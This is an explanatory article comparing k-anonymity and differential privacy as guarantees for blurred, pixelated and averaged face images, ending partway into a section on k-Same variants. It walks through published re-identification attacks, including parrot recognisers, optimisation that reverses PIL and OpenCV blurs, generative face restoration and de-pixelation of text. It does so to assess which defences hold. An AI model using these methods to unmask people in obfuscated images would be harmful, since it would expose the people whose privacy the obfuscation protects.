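# k-anonymity and differential privacy as guarantees for obfuscated images

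## Background: obfuscated images and the two guarantees

Obfuscating an image means changing it to hide who or what it shows. Google does it to faces in Street View, television producers do it to anonymous interviewees, and developers do it to pictures before training machine-learning models on them. Most of the usual methods don't guarantee how much they hide. People who publish tables of personal data have had such guarantees for decades, and researchers have since adapted two of them, k-anonymity (from 1998) and differential privacy (from 2006), to images. Whether the adaptations work depends on details of the original definitions.

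The setting is nearly always the same. A data holder obfuscates images of people, then publishes them or trains a model on them, and an attacker who obtains the result tries to identify the people. In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) consider a camera operator who shares surveillance video for a worthwhile purpose, and a recipient who runs face recognition software on it using a database of driving licence photographs. In *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, Croft, Sack and Shi (2021) discuss two similar cases, bystanders in other people's holiday photos and shoppers whose age and sex interest a retailer.

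Re-identification means correctly linking an obfuscated image to the person it shows. An attacker can often find other photographs of the same people (auxiliary images) on social media, can usually look up or guess the obfuscation method, and can easily obtain a strong recognition model. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, Reilly and Fan assume the attacker has all three, which seems the right default.

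Four kinds of obfuscation are common. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Pixelation divides the image into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value. Masking paints over a region with a single colour, usually black. Generative replacement swaps the original face or object for one made by a generative model.

A black mask over the whole face removes all the information in it, including the expression, the direction of gaze and whatever else made the picture worth sharing. Croft and colleagues cite studies in which users of photo-sharing sites strongly disliked how such masks look. The other methods deliberately keep some of the information, but it is difficult to know how much of what they keep could identify the person.

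Face recognition software is the natural way to test whether an obfuscated face can still be identified. The software first crops, rotates and scales the face so that the eyes land in roughly the same place every time. It then treats the face as a list of grey values. In the report by Newton and colleagues, each face has 99 columns and 134 rows, or 13,266 values. The software measures the distance between the face to be identified, called the *probe*, and each face in a *gallery* of known people, then ranks the gallery from nearest to farthest.

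Comparing raw pixels works poorly, so the software usually reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers first. Eigenfaces, the 1991 method that Newton and colleagues used, subtracts the average face and keeps only the directions in which faces differ most. Current systems compute the list with a neural network but compare probe with gallery in the same way. The usual score is the share of probes for which the software ranks the right person first. The software always returns some nearest face, even for a probe that contains no face. If the holder has blacked out every face, all the probes are identical and the attacker is right once in N tries, where N is the number of people in the gallery. For forty people that is 2.5%, and no obfuscation can lower the rate further for an attacker who knows the list of candidates.

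### k-anonymity

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency, the Group Insurance Commission, removed the names from the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, then gave the records to researchers and sold a copy to industry. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list included names, birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes. Six people on it shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code, so these details were enough to identify the governor's medical record.

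None of the three columns identifies anyone alone. Together they do, and Sweeney estimated that they single out 87% of the US population. A set of columns that an attacker could look up elsewhere and use in this way is a *quasi-identifier*. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values that occurs in it occurs in at least k rows. Here are six of the eleven rows of Sweeney's own example, without the column for race, which has the same value in all six:

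| Row | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
| 2 | 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| 3 | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| 4 | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| 5 | 1964 | f | 0213* | obesity |
| 6 | 1964 | f | 0213* | chest pain |

The quasi-identifier is birth year, sex and ZIP code, and k is 2. The holder achieved this by replacing each full birth date with a year and the last digit of each ZIP code with a star. An attacker who looks for a woman born in 1964 with ZIP code 02139 finds rows 5 and 6 and can't tell which is hers. Without other information, the attacker picks the right row with probability at most 1/k. A larger k gives the attacker more candidates but makes the table less precise.

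An attacker looking for a woman born in 1965 can't tell which of rows 3 and 4 is hers, but still learns that she has hypertension, because both rows list it. k-anonymity limits the matching of people to rows, but not what the rows in a group have in common.

A second release does more damage, because two tables that each satisfy k-anonymity can together reveal a person's sensitive value. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) gives the example of Marcia, a state employee who is also a client of a company that helps people with their credit. The state and the company each publish a table with k = 4 that includes credit scores. Marcia's group has the scores 650, 590, 597 and 613 in the state's table, and 815, 613, 376 and 727 in the company's. Only 613 appears in both groups, so anyone who knows that Marcia is in both tables can tell that it is her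 score.

Sweeney's remedy for this kind of attack is to base each later release on the earlier one, or to treat every column already published as part of the quasi-identifier. This works for a single careful data holder, but it doesn't help much when two organisations publish without coordinating. Sweeney also explicitly assumed that the holder can identify which columns an attacker might find elsewhere, and conceded that a holder who gets this wrong may release data that is less anonymous than intended. The assumption can at least be defended for a table of hospital visits. It is harder to defend for faces, because an attacker could find nearly everything about a face in another photograph.

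### Differential privacy

Exact statistics can reveal one person's data even when they cover many people. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires Rick, and then announces an average of $505,000. Total pay rose from $12.5 million to $13.13 million, so Rick earns $630,000. If the company had added a little random noise to both averages, nobody could tell how much of the change came from Rick's salary and how much from the noise.

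Differential privacy turns this into a definition. Take a *mechanism* M, meaning any randomised computation on data, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. Such a pair are *neighbouring inputs*. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, because the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the *privacy loss*, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the data. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

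"Differ in one person's data" commonly means either that one dataset has an extra person, or that both datasets are the same size and one person's record has been replaced with another's. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with privacy loss ε under the first definition has at most 2ε under the second. A stated ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs of datasets count as neighbours.

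Differential privacy does not protect against what an attacker could have learnt without a person's data. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of a smoker whose insurer reads a study linking smoking to cancer. The insurer may raise the smoker's premiums, but it would have done so even if the smoker had not taken part in the study, so differential privacy does not count this as a leak. They also stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm, and that many algorithms can meet it for the same task, some far more accurate than others.

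The best known is the Laplace mechanism, which publishes a number f(D) with random noise added. The *sensitivity* Δ is the most that f can change between two neighbouring inputs. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε, whose density at x is e^(−|x|/b)/(2b). If D and D′ are neighbouring inputs, the density of an output r is proportional to e^(−ε|r − f(D)|/Δ) for D and to e^(−ε|r − f(D′)|/Δ) for D′. By the triangle inequality, the ratio of the two is at most e^(ε|f(D) − f(D′)|/Δ). This is at most e^ε because f(D) and f(D′) differ by at most Δ, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

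Fioretto and colleagues use the example of the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. Exchanging one person for another changes the average by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 years. Setting ε = 0.5, which gives strong privacy, makes the scale of the noise 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The published average loses almost no accuracy, since it lies within about 0.06 years of the true average 95% of the time.

The noise in the example can be small because a trusted curator sees all 10,000 true ages and adds noise once, to their average. This is the *central model*. In the *local model*, each person adds noise to their own data before anyone else sees it. Exchanging one age for another can now change the reported number by 100, so at ε = 0.5 the scale of the noise is 200 years, and a single report is useless. Averaging all 10,000 reports reduces the typical error (the standard deviation) to 2.8 years, which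 is still a hundred times the error in the central model. An obfuscated photograph released by itself is in the same position as a single local report, whoever does the obfuscating, because the noise has to cover one record and there are no other records to average it with.

The δ in the definition allows a small departure from the e^ε rule. Gaussian noise requires this because its tails fall off so fast that the ratio between two neighbours' probability densities eventually exceeds any fixed bound. The advantage of Gaussian noise is that it depends on sensitivity measured as straight-line distance. For an output of d numbers, this distance can be smaller by a factor of up to √d than the sum of absolute changes that the Laplace mechanism uses, which is a large reduction when d is in the thousands. Fioretto and colleagues want δ far below one over the number of people, because a mechanism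 that picks one of n records at random and prints it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Three properties follow from the definition alone, whatever the mechanism.

Post-processing the output, meaning any computation on it that doesn't go back to the original data, does not increase ε. If g is such a computation, then g(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that g maps into S, and the differential privacy inequality already holds for that set. Sharpening a noisy image or running even the best recogniser on it counts as post-processing.

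*Composition.* If the same data go through two mechanisms with independent noise, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the privacy losses add up to ε₁ + ε₂. Marcia would have fared better here, because two releases weaken the guarantee by a known amount even if the two organisations don't know about each other.

*Group privacy* extends the guarantee to datasets that differ in k people. Changing one person at a time turns the first dataset into the second in k steps between neighbours. Each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps change it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

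### From ε to the chance of a correct name

A likelihood ratio is hard to explain to someone whose face is in the picture. That person wants to know how likely the attacker is to name them correctly, and under one assumption this probability can be calculated exactly.

Suppose an obfuscated image y shows one of N people, all equally likely beforehand, and the attacker holds the very image of each person that might have gone into the mechanism: x₁ to x_N. Suppose also that *any* two images count as neighbours. By Bayes' rule the probability that y came from xᵢ is the likelihood of y given xᵢ, divided by the sum of the likelihoods of y given each of the N candidates. None of the other N − 1 likelihoods can be smaller than e^(−ε) times the one for xᵢ. So the probability is at most 1/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−ε)), or, after multiplying through by e^ε,

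P(correct name) ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1).

The argument does not depend on the attacker's method, so the ceiling holds for every recogniser, present or future. The ceiling cannot be lowered in general, because a mechanism that prints the true name with exactly this probability, and otherwise one of the wrong names at random, satisfies ε-differential privacy and meets the ceiling.

Reilly and Fan test their methods on a set of photographs of 40 people. With N = 40 and ε = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.649/(1.649 + 39), or about 4.1%, against 2.5% for a blind guess. Larger values look very different:

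| Privacy loss ε | Ceiling for N = 40 | Ceiling for N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 0.00016% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 79.2% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 2.2% |

*Techniques d'anonymisation tabulaire* (2020), a French guide to anonymising tables, also gives the last figure in the right-hand column, as a sign that an ε of around 10 can protect well when there are many candidates. That is true, but an attacker with a photograph seldom faces a million equally likely candidates. Composition also quickly weakens the protection that smaller values of ε give. Ten obfuscated photographs of the same person at ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of 5, which raises the ceiling for forty people from 4.1% to 79.2%.

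When the candidates are not equally likely, odds are easier to work with. Seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds on a given person by at most e^ε. If the clothes and the street in the background have already cut forty candidates down to two, the attacker starts at 50% and at ε = 0.5 can reach 62%. Differential privacy does not limit what the attacker infers from such auxiliary knowledge, only how far the release can then shift the odds. The 1/k of k-anonymity is an absolute probability, and the same kind of clues can raise the attacker's probability above it.

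Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough?*, objected early on that people treat ε as an absolute measure when it is relative. In their example, a school publishes a noisy average of days absent for three of four students, leaving out the one on academic probation. An attacker who knows all four attendance records tries to identify the omitted student. Before the release, each student has a 25% chance of being the one omitted. In one run at ε = 5 the attacker became 97% sure of the right student, and at ε = 0.5 only 35% sure, both close to what the formula gives for N = 4 (98.0% and 35.5%).

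For mechanisms with a δ, *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result, which implies a ceiling of e^ε/N + δ for N equally likely candidates. At ε = 0.5 and N = 40, that is again 4.1%, plus δ. At large ε this formula exceeds 100%, and a ceiling based on the exact noise distribution is more useful. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the ceiling Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/N) + Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the straight-line sensitivity. With 40 candidates, this ceiling is 17% when σ equals Δ and 4.4% when σ is four times Δ.

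An attack may or may not work when ε is large. Kulynych and colleagues examine the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6. On a standard analysis, an attacker's chance of inferring some fact about a person could rise by more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues calculate a worst-case rise of 52 points, and a rise of less than 0.001 points for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A small ε never makes re-identification impossible, and even at ε = 0 an attacker still guesses right once in N. Software vendors' guarantees that re-identification is impossible are one reason why NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

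The whole calculation assumes that any two images are neighbours, which is a choice the designer of a mechanism has to make. Tables offer a natural choice because their rows belong to people. Sweeney assumes that every row belongs to one person and that no person has two rows. Neighbouring datasets in differential privacy follow the same model, and Kulynych and colleagues add that the change from one neighbour to the other has to cover *all* the data about whoever the guarantee is for. Newton and colleagues could keep something like rows because they start from a set of faces with exactly one image per person. But a single photograph has no such structure. Croft and colleagues describe it as one numeric representation of one individual, in place of a database of individuals. None of the 13,266 grey values in a face belongs to anybody in particular, a street scene may hold a dozen people,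 and any one of them may appear in hundreds of other pictures. The designer therefore has to decide what in an image corresponds to a row.

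## Why blurring and pixelation alone guarantee nothing

For ordinary blurring and pixelation, it hardly matters what the designer picks as the equivalent of a row, because the same image always produces the same output. Suppose two neighbouring images produce different outputs, and y is the output of the first. The first image produces y with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, so differential privacy requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. No finite ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, and with δ = 1 every method satisfies the definition. A fixed transformation is therefore differentially private only if all neighbouring images produce the same output. A black mask over the whole face achieves this, with ε = 0.

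k-anonymity doesn't require randomness, so a fixed transformation could satisfy it, provided that every output fits at least k people equally well. Pixelation does nothing to arrange this. If the holder cuts a face of 224 × 224 grey pixels into blocks of 16 × 16, 196 block averages remain. Each can take 256 values, which allows about 10^472 different outputs for a world of some eight billion people. Two people may happen to share one, but the method doesn't make them.

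An attacker can identify a person in a blurred or pixelated image without reversing the obfuscation. The attacker applies the same blur or pixelation to photographs of the people who might be in the picture and sees which result is closest. If they have the original photograph, the match is exact.

### A four-pixel example

Take a row of four grey values: 40, 80, 200 and 120. A very narrow Gaussian blur gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. (At the two ends, the edge pixel stands in for the missing neighbour.) The blurred row is 50, 100, 150, 140. Someone who sees only this row, but knows the weights, can call the original values a, b, c and d and multiply everything by four:

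- 3a + b = 200
- a + 2b + c = 400
- b + 2c + d = 600
- c + 3d = 560

The first equation gives b = 200 − 3a, the second then gives c = 5a, and the third gives d = 400 − 7a. Substituting these into the last equation gives 1200 − 16a = 560, so a = 40, b = 80, c = 200 and d = 120. All four original values can therefore be recovered from the blurred image.

A photograph gives thousands of equations instead of four, but the principle is the same. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) points out that full-precision Gaussian blur never maps two different images to the same result. But small errors in the blurred values grow when the blur is undone. If the two middle values in the example were off by one, at 99 and 151, the same algebra would give 42, 74, 206 and 118, with errors of up to six grey levels. Wider blurs amplify errors much more. Image software usually stores pixel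 values as whole numbers, so real blurs are harder to undo than the algebra suggests.

A swirl filter moves pixels around without averaging them. Tech Policy Press's *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now* recounts a case from nearly twenty years ago, described by the forensics expert Hany Farid, in which a criminal posted photographs of himself with his face swirled in Photoshop. Running the same tool backwards was enough to identify him.

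Pixelation in blocks of two, by contrast, turns the original row into 60, 60, 160, 160. Any row whose first two values add up to 120 and whose last two add up to 320 gives the same result. There are 121 such pairs for the first block and 191 for the second, which makes 23,111 possible rows. No calculation on the pixelated row can determine which of them was the original.

But the attacker rarely has to choose among 23,111 rows. Vitaly Shmatikov, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Digital Trends that the attacker can often narrow the picture down to a small set of people and only needs to work out which one it shows. Suppose it shows either Anna or Ben, and the attacker has another photograph of each. Anna's has the values 50, 84, 190 and 126, which pixelate to 67 and 158. Ben's has 94, 70, 150 and 126, which pixelate to 82 and 138. The released values, 60 and 160, are much closer to Anna's,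 so the attacker can guess that it is Anna without recovering the lost detail.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a general version of this by comparing the range of photographs that each of two people could produce. Full-precision blurring leaves the two ranges exactly as easy to tell apart as before. Pixelation never makes them easier to tell apart and usually makes them harder, but an all-black image and an all-white one remain perfectly distinct at any block size.

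### Tests on faces and text, 2003 to 2016

Newton and colleagues tested various improvised obfuscations on 200 faces from FERET, a US Army collection. A random guess would be right 0.5% of the time. In what they call naive recognition, the attacker compares the obfuscated faces with a gallery of clear ones. In parrot recognition, the attacker first obfuscates the gallery in the same way and retrains the recogniser on it. More generally, a *parrot attack* is any attack in which someone obfuscates their own labelled images by the holder's method, then trains a recogniser on them or uses one to match against them.

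| Obfuscation | Naive recognition | Parrot recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| T-shaped mask over eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Black over the whole face | 0% | 0% |

The bar defeats naive recognition because it adds a large black patch to every probe but to no gallery face, and the patch outweighs the differences between people. Once the gallery faces have the same patch, it cancels out, and the match depends on the rest of the face. Pixelation barely hindered even naive recognition.

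These figures overstate the attacker's success in one respect, because the gallery held the same photographs that Newton and colleagues had obfuscated. A fixed method gives the same result each time it is applied to the same photograph, so a score of about 100% was to be expected wherever the obfuscation kept people distinct at all. Newton and colleagues chose this set-up so that the recogniser's own errors wouldn't make an obfuscation look more effective. Even without obfuscation, Eigenfaces recognised little more than 70% of people when tested with two different photographs of each person, taken within five minutes of each other. The test therefore shows that k-anonymity fails, but not how well an attacker would do with other photographs.

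They also tried a third arrangement, with the obfuscated faces as the gallery and the clear ones as probes. It made the most difference for random noise. When they replaced 9,000 of the 13,266 pixels with random grey values, naive recognition fell to 1%, but swapping the gallery and probes raised it to 70%.

Text is an easier target than a face because the attacker can generate all the candidates. In 2007 a blogger named Venkatraman proposed attacking a pixelated account number by rendering every possible number, pixelating each one and keeping whichever came closest to the published picture. Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, extended the idea to passages of any length. Pixelating one character doesn't affect distant ones, so a search can work through the text from left to right, a few characters at a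 time. They also trained hidden Markov models, which infer the hidden characters from the pixelated blocks. These models also learn which sequences are likely in English, so they rank "qu" above "uq" where the two look identical after pixelation.

On English sentences with blocks as large as the font size, the recovered text scored between 91% and 96%. The score is 100% minus the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the original length. A model trained on random addresses also correctly recovered an email address from a screenshot that a third party had pixelated for the test. The attacker needs to know the font, its size, the size of the blocks and the exact position of the grid. Finding the position takes trial and error, and accuracy drops quickly with each pixel of error. Hill and colleagues recommend using a solid bar instead of pixelation. They suggest that putting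 a placeholder in the document before turning it into an image is even better, because a bar still reveals the length of what it covers.

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) ran the test on faces that was missing in 2003, in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*. They ran a parrot attack with neural networks, using separate photographs for training and testing. Their larger dataset had about 60,000 training photographs of 530 celebrities and ten test photographs of each person. Pixelation in 16 × 16 blocks reduced each face to 14 × 14 values. The network still ranked the correct name first for 57.6% of the pixelated faces, compared with 75.5% for clear faces and 0.19% for guessing. The correct name was among its top five for 72% of the pixelated faces.

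On a smaller dataset of 40 people, the same block size left only 6 × 7 values per face, but the network still identified 96% of the photographs correctly, about as often as without any obfuscation. McPherson and colleagues also used this dataset to test YouTube's face blurring. They didn't know how the blurring worked, so they uploaded a video of the training faces, had YouTube blur it and trained a network on the result. They couldn't recognise any of the blurred faces by eye, but the network was right 57.75% of the time, compared with 95% for clear faces and 2.5% for guessing.

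YouTube's blur returned slightly different results for identical frames, so it was not quite a fixed transformation, and it is reasonable to ask whether it could have had a finite ε. Under the formula e^ε/(e^ε + N − 1), an attacker who is right 57.75% of the time with 40 candidates implies that e^ε is at least 53, so ε is at least about 4. Attacks can only give a lower limit on ε. A better network might have raised that limit, and the networks used in 2016 were simple by the standards of the time, as McPherson and colleagues say.

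### Reversing the blurs in common software

Unlike a parrot attack, the main attack in *Privacy Blur*, a December 2025 study by Meta researchers, requires no labelled pictures of the candidates, because it reconstructs the hidden region itself. The researchers tested it on two widely used image libraries, PIL and OpenCV, whose blurs differ from the textbook version. PIL's blur makes three passes along the rows and three down the columns, rounding the values after each pass. OpenCV's, in the form they tested, takes an unweighted average over a window and then rounds. The rounding destroys some information, so solving the equations exactly, as in the four-pixel example, no longer works.

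The attacker instead looks for an approximate solution. If y is the blurred image and G is the blurring program, this is an image x that makes the distance ‖y − G(x)‖ as small as possible. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, blurs a copy, measures the copy's distance from y, calculates how each pixel of the unblurred image should change to reduce that distance, and adjusts them all slightly. The attacker repeats these steps 5,000 times. Rounding is an obstacle because a small change in a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the calculation gives no direction. Mahloujifar and colleagues rewrite the blurring code so that it still rounds, but the calculation of directions ignores the rounding.

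The attacker must know the exact program, how it rounds values and treats the image's edges, how strong the blur is, which region it covers, and how the software blended that region into the rest of the image. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this requirement strong but somewhat realistic, since some data releases include their obfuscation code and an attacker can sometimes see which region is blurred.

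They showed a few reconstructed faces but measured success only on digits and number plates, because trying to recognise real people would have been an ethical problem. The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of clean handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers from Street View. They tested whether a model trained on clear images could read each obfuscated image before and after reversal. Separately, in what they call a *discrimination attack*, they trained a classifier on labelled obfuscated digits, which is a parrot attack with ten candidates.

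| Obfuscation | Plates, before → after reversal | MNIST, after reversal | MNIST, trained classifier | SVHN, after reversal | SVHN, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blur | 35% → 88% | 79.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 84% |
| Large blur | 26% → 60% | 58.8% | 95.8% | 55.4% | 72% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6% → 24.6% | 23.4% | 83.5% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 blocks | 23% → 23% | 14.7% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
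| Pixelation, 1 block | 22% → 22% | 5.6% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

The figures for plates are the percentages of characters read correctly. Here "4 × 4" means the whole image is divided into sixteen blocks, whereas McPherson and colleagues' "16 × 16" is the size of each block in pixels. The plate reader scored 22% even on a plate of one uniform colour, probably because it relies on the fixed layout of European plates, so 24.6% is only slightly better than its score with no visible characters.

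Reversal fails on pixelation for the reason the four-pixel example suggests. Pixelating 60, 60, 160, 160 gives the same row, so the pixelated image is already a perfect solution and the search has nothing to improve. Yet with sixteen blocks, the classifier correctly identified 83.5% of the MNIST digits, while only 23.4% were readable after reversal. A holder who tested only for reversal would have concluded that sixteen blocks were safe. McPherson and colleagues had attacked MNIST at the same two resolutions nine years earlier and got almost identical results, 83.4% for sixteen blocks and 52.1% for four.

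Mahloujifar and colleagues describe the discrimination attack as weaker than reversal in one place and as "much stronger" in another. It is weaker because it only picks one of a few known options, while a reversal could reveal a face or number that was not on any list. Picking the right person from a list is still enough to re-identify them. The attack is stronger in the sense that it assumes more, since the attacker needs similarly obfuscated images with their true labels. Someone who knows the method and has photographs of the candidates can easily produce these by obfuscating the photographs.

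They conclude that pixelation "with the right parameters" is a good replacement for blurring, partly because models trained on pixelated pictures lose little accuracy. They regard the earlier attacks as limited to small, somewhat artificial datasets, and the lower SVHN figures support the view that messy photographs are harder to tell apart than clean digits. Still, 55% is well above what a single block allows, and McPherson and colleagues used real photographs of 530 celebrities, though with 196 blocks per face instead of sixteen. Coarser pixelation clearly protects better, but we lack a way to calculate how coarse it must be, since that depends on who the candidates are and how much they differ. Adding a little noise to the blocks barely changed the results at the level the study used.

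### Restoring faces with generative models

Unlike the reversal attack, generative restoration models use knowledge of what a face or a number plate looks like. They learn from many clear images which details are likely, then fill them in. This helps when a heavy blur leaves little fine detail, but it also means the restored face can be convincing and still belong to the wrong person.

*Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (2025) presents *Revelio*, a method meant to preserve a person's identity when restoring a blurred face. A diffusion model, which builds an image out of noise in small steps, makes a preliminary restoration guided by the blurred face. A second model then retrieves related pictures, which the method uses to improve the restoration. Revelio re-identified heavily blurred faces from large public datasets with more than 95% accuracy. It is designed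 to exploit a generative model's tendency to memorise its training images, so the details that make a restored face recognisable need not all come from the blurred picture.

Restoration models that haven't been adapted to the task can do much worse. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) considers an image-generation service that gives some users only blurred previews, and tests whether those users could sharpen them with existing software. One generative restorer, DiffBIR, improved two standard measures of similarity to the sharp image by only 4.4% and 1.8%, and the pictures stayed visibly blurred. This is reassuring for the service, which wants to withhold image quality, but less so for a person in a blurred photograph. The paper didn't test whether anyone could be identified, and McPherson and colleagues' network recognised people in blurred pictures without sharpening them.

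An attacker may not need to sharpen a blurred face before recognising it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues compared two approaches on blurred photographs of 854 celebrities. One restored each face with a neural network and passed it to a recogniser trained on clear photographs. The other trained a recogniser directly on blurred photographs, and did better. The strongest attack re-identified 692 of the 854 people, or 81%, where a person counted as re-identified if the recogniser got at least two of five test photographs right.

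Restoration is post-processing, so it can't add information about the original. It can make the information easier to use for a human viewer or a recogniser trained only on clear faces, but a recogniser trained on blurred faces doesn't need it. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact strength of the blur either. When Tekli and colleagues withheld the setting from the attacker, a recogniser trained on one fairly wide blur, with a window of 37 × 37 pixels, worked against the widest range of other blurs.

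## k-anonymity for faces: averaging groups of k people

Newton and colleagues, whose parrot attack defeated pixelation, proposed in the same report a method that deliberately gives different people the same picture, which pixelation does only occasionally and by accident. The holder of the images sorts the faces into groups of at least k people and publishes one shared face for everyone in a group. A parrot attack cannot distinguish people within a group, because no recogniser can tell identical pictures apart.

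### The definition and the k-Same algorithm

Newton and colleagues start from a *person-specific* face set, which contains M aligned images of M different people. The data holder replaces each image with a released face and keeps any duplicates, so the release also contains M images. The release is k-anonymous if every released face corresponds to at least k of the originals, which in practice means that each face appears at least k times.

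Two crude methods achieve this with k = M. The holder can black out every face, or replace every face with the average of them all. Both leave the attacker with a one-in-M chance of guessing correctly, but the average looks more like the people it replaces. Newton and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between originals and replacements for a pair of faces. The black image was more than 14,000 away from each face, and the average was about 2,150 away. Averaging over smaller groups keeps more detail, especially if the people in a group already look alike.

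Finding the best possible groups is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for large sets. The *k-Same* algorithm takes a shortcut:

1. Pick any face that is still in the set.
2. Use Eigenfaces to rank the remaining faces by their distance from it, and take the k closest, counting the face itself.
3. Average these k faces pixel by pixel.
4. Add k copies of the average to the release, and remove the k originals from the set.
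5. Repeat until fewer than 2k faces remain, then put all of them in one last group.

The last step makes sure nobody is left over. With eight faces and k = 3, the algorithm forms a group of three and a group of five. A variant called k-Same-Eigen averages the shorter Eigenfaces lists instead of the pixels, which makes the faces blurrier.

Here is an example with k = 3 and six faces, each with only two grey values:

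| Person | Original | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60, 100 | 70, 100 |
| Ben | 72, 108 | 70, 100 |
| Carla | 78, 92 | 70, 100 |
| Dan | 150, 160 | 160, 160 |
| Eva | 164, 178 | 160, 160 |
| Felix | 166, 142 | 160, 160 |

Suppose the algorithm picks Anna first. Ben is 14.4 away from her, Carla 19.7, and the others more than 100, so Anna, Ben and Carla form a group. Their first values average (60 + 72 + 78)/3 = 70, and their second values average (100 + 108 + 92)/3 = 100. Three faces remain, which is fewer than 2k = 6, so they form the last group.

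An attacker might have all six originals and a recogniser that matches each released image to the nearest one. The original nearest to (70, 100) is Ben's, so the recogniser labels all three copies "Ben" and is right once. It labels all three copies of (160, 160) "Dan" and is again right once. It identifies two of the six images correctly, or exactly 1/k.

### Why no recogniser can beat 1/k

Newton and colleagues prove that no face recognition software can link a released k-Same face to the right original with probability above 1/k. In a short version of the proof, a group has m people, where m is at least k, and the release contains m identical copies of their shared face, one for each member. Let qᵢ be the probability that the software, given this face, names member i. On member i's own copy, the software is right with probability qᵢ, so its average success over the m copies is (q₁ + … +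 q_m)/m. The software gives one name at a time, so the q's add up to at most 1, and the average is at most 1/m, which is at most 1/k.

Newton and colleagues argue by cases. If the software's k best matches are exactly the k members of the group, each is equally likely to be the correct match. If some of the best matches are outside the group, the software can only do worse. If an attacker who already knows the group tries each member's name in turn, only one of the k answers is correct.

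The proof does not depend on Eigenfaces or on how many photographs the attacker holds, so it also covers future recognisers. But 1/k is an average over the group. In the example, the recogniser is always right about Ben's picture and always wrong about Anna's and Carla's, but the attacker can't tell which of the three answers is right.

Newton and colleagues then tested both versions of k-Same on 805 faces from FERET, with k from 2 to 100. The recognition rate stayed below the 1/k ceiling throughout. At k = 2 it was about 49%, which is 1.6% below the ceiling. At k = 100, where the ceiling is 1%, it was roughly 0.4% for the pixel version (63% below the ceiling) and 0.2% for k-Same-Eigen (81% below). Swapping gallery and probes gave similar results, as did the parrot attack, which had succeeded on every pixelated face.

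Meng and Sun explain in *Face De-identification with Perfect Privacy Protection* that recognition rates can fall below 1/k when groups overlap. The average of one group may lie closest to somebody in another, so the recogniser matches it to the wrong person. This gives no extra protection against an attacker with the originals, who could rerun the algorithm, find out who is in each group, and raise the rate back to 1/k.

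### What the later versions changed

Averaging pixels leaves ghostly double contours if the eyes and mouths of the original faces are slightly out of line. *k-Same-M* avoids this with an active appearance model, which describes a face by a list of numbers for its shape and texture. The data holder averages these numbers and draws a new face from the result. Everyone in a group gets the same face, so the k-anonymity proof still holds.

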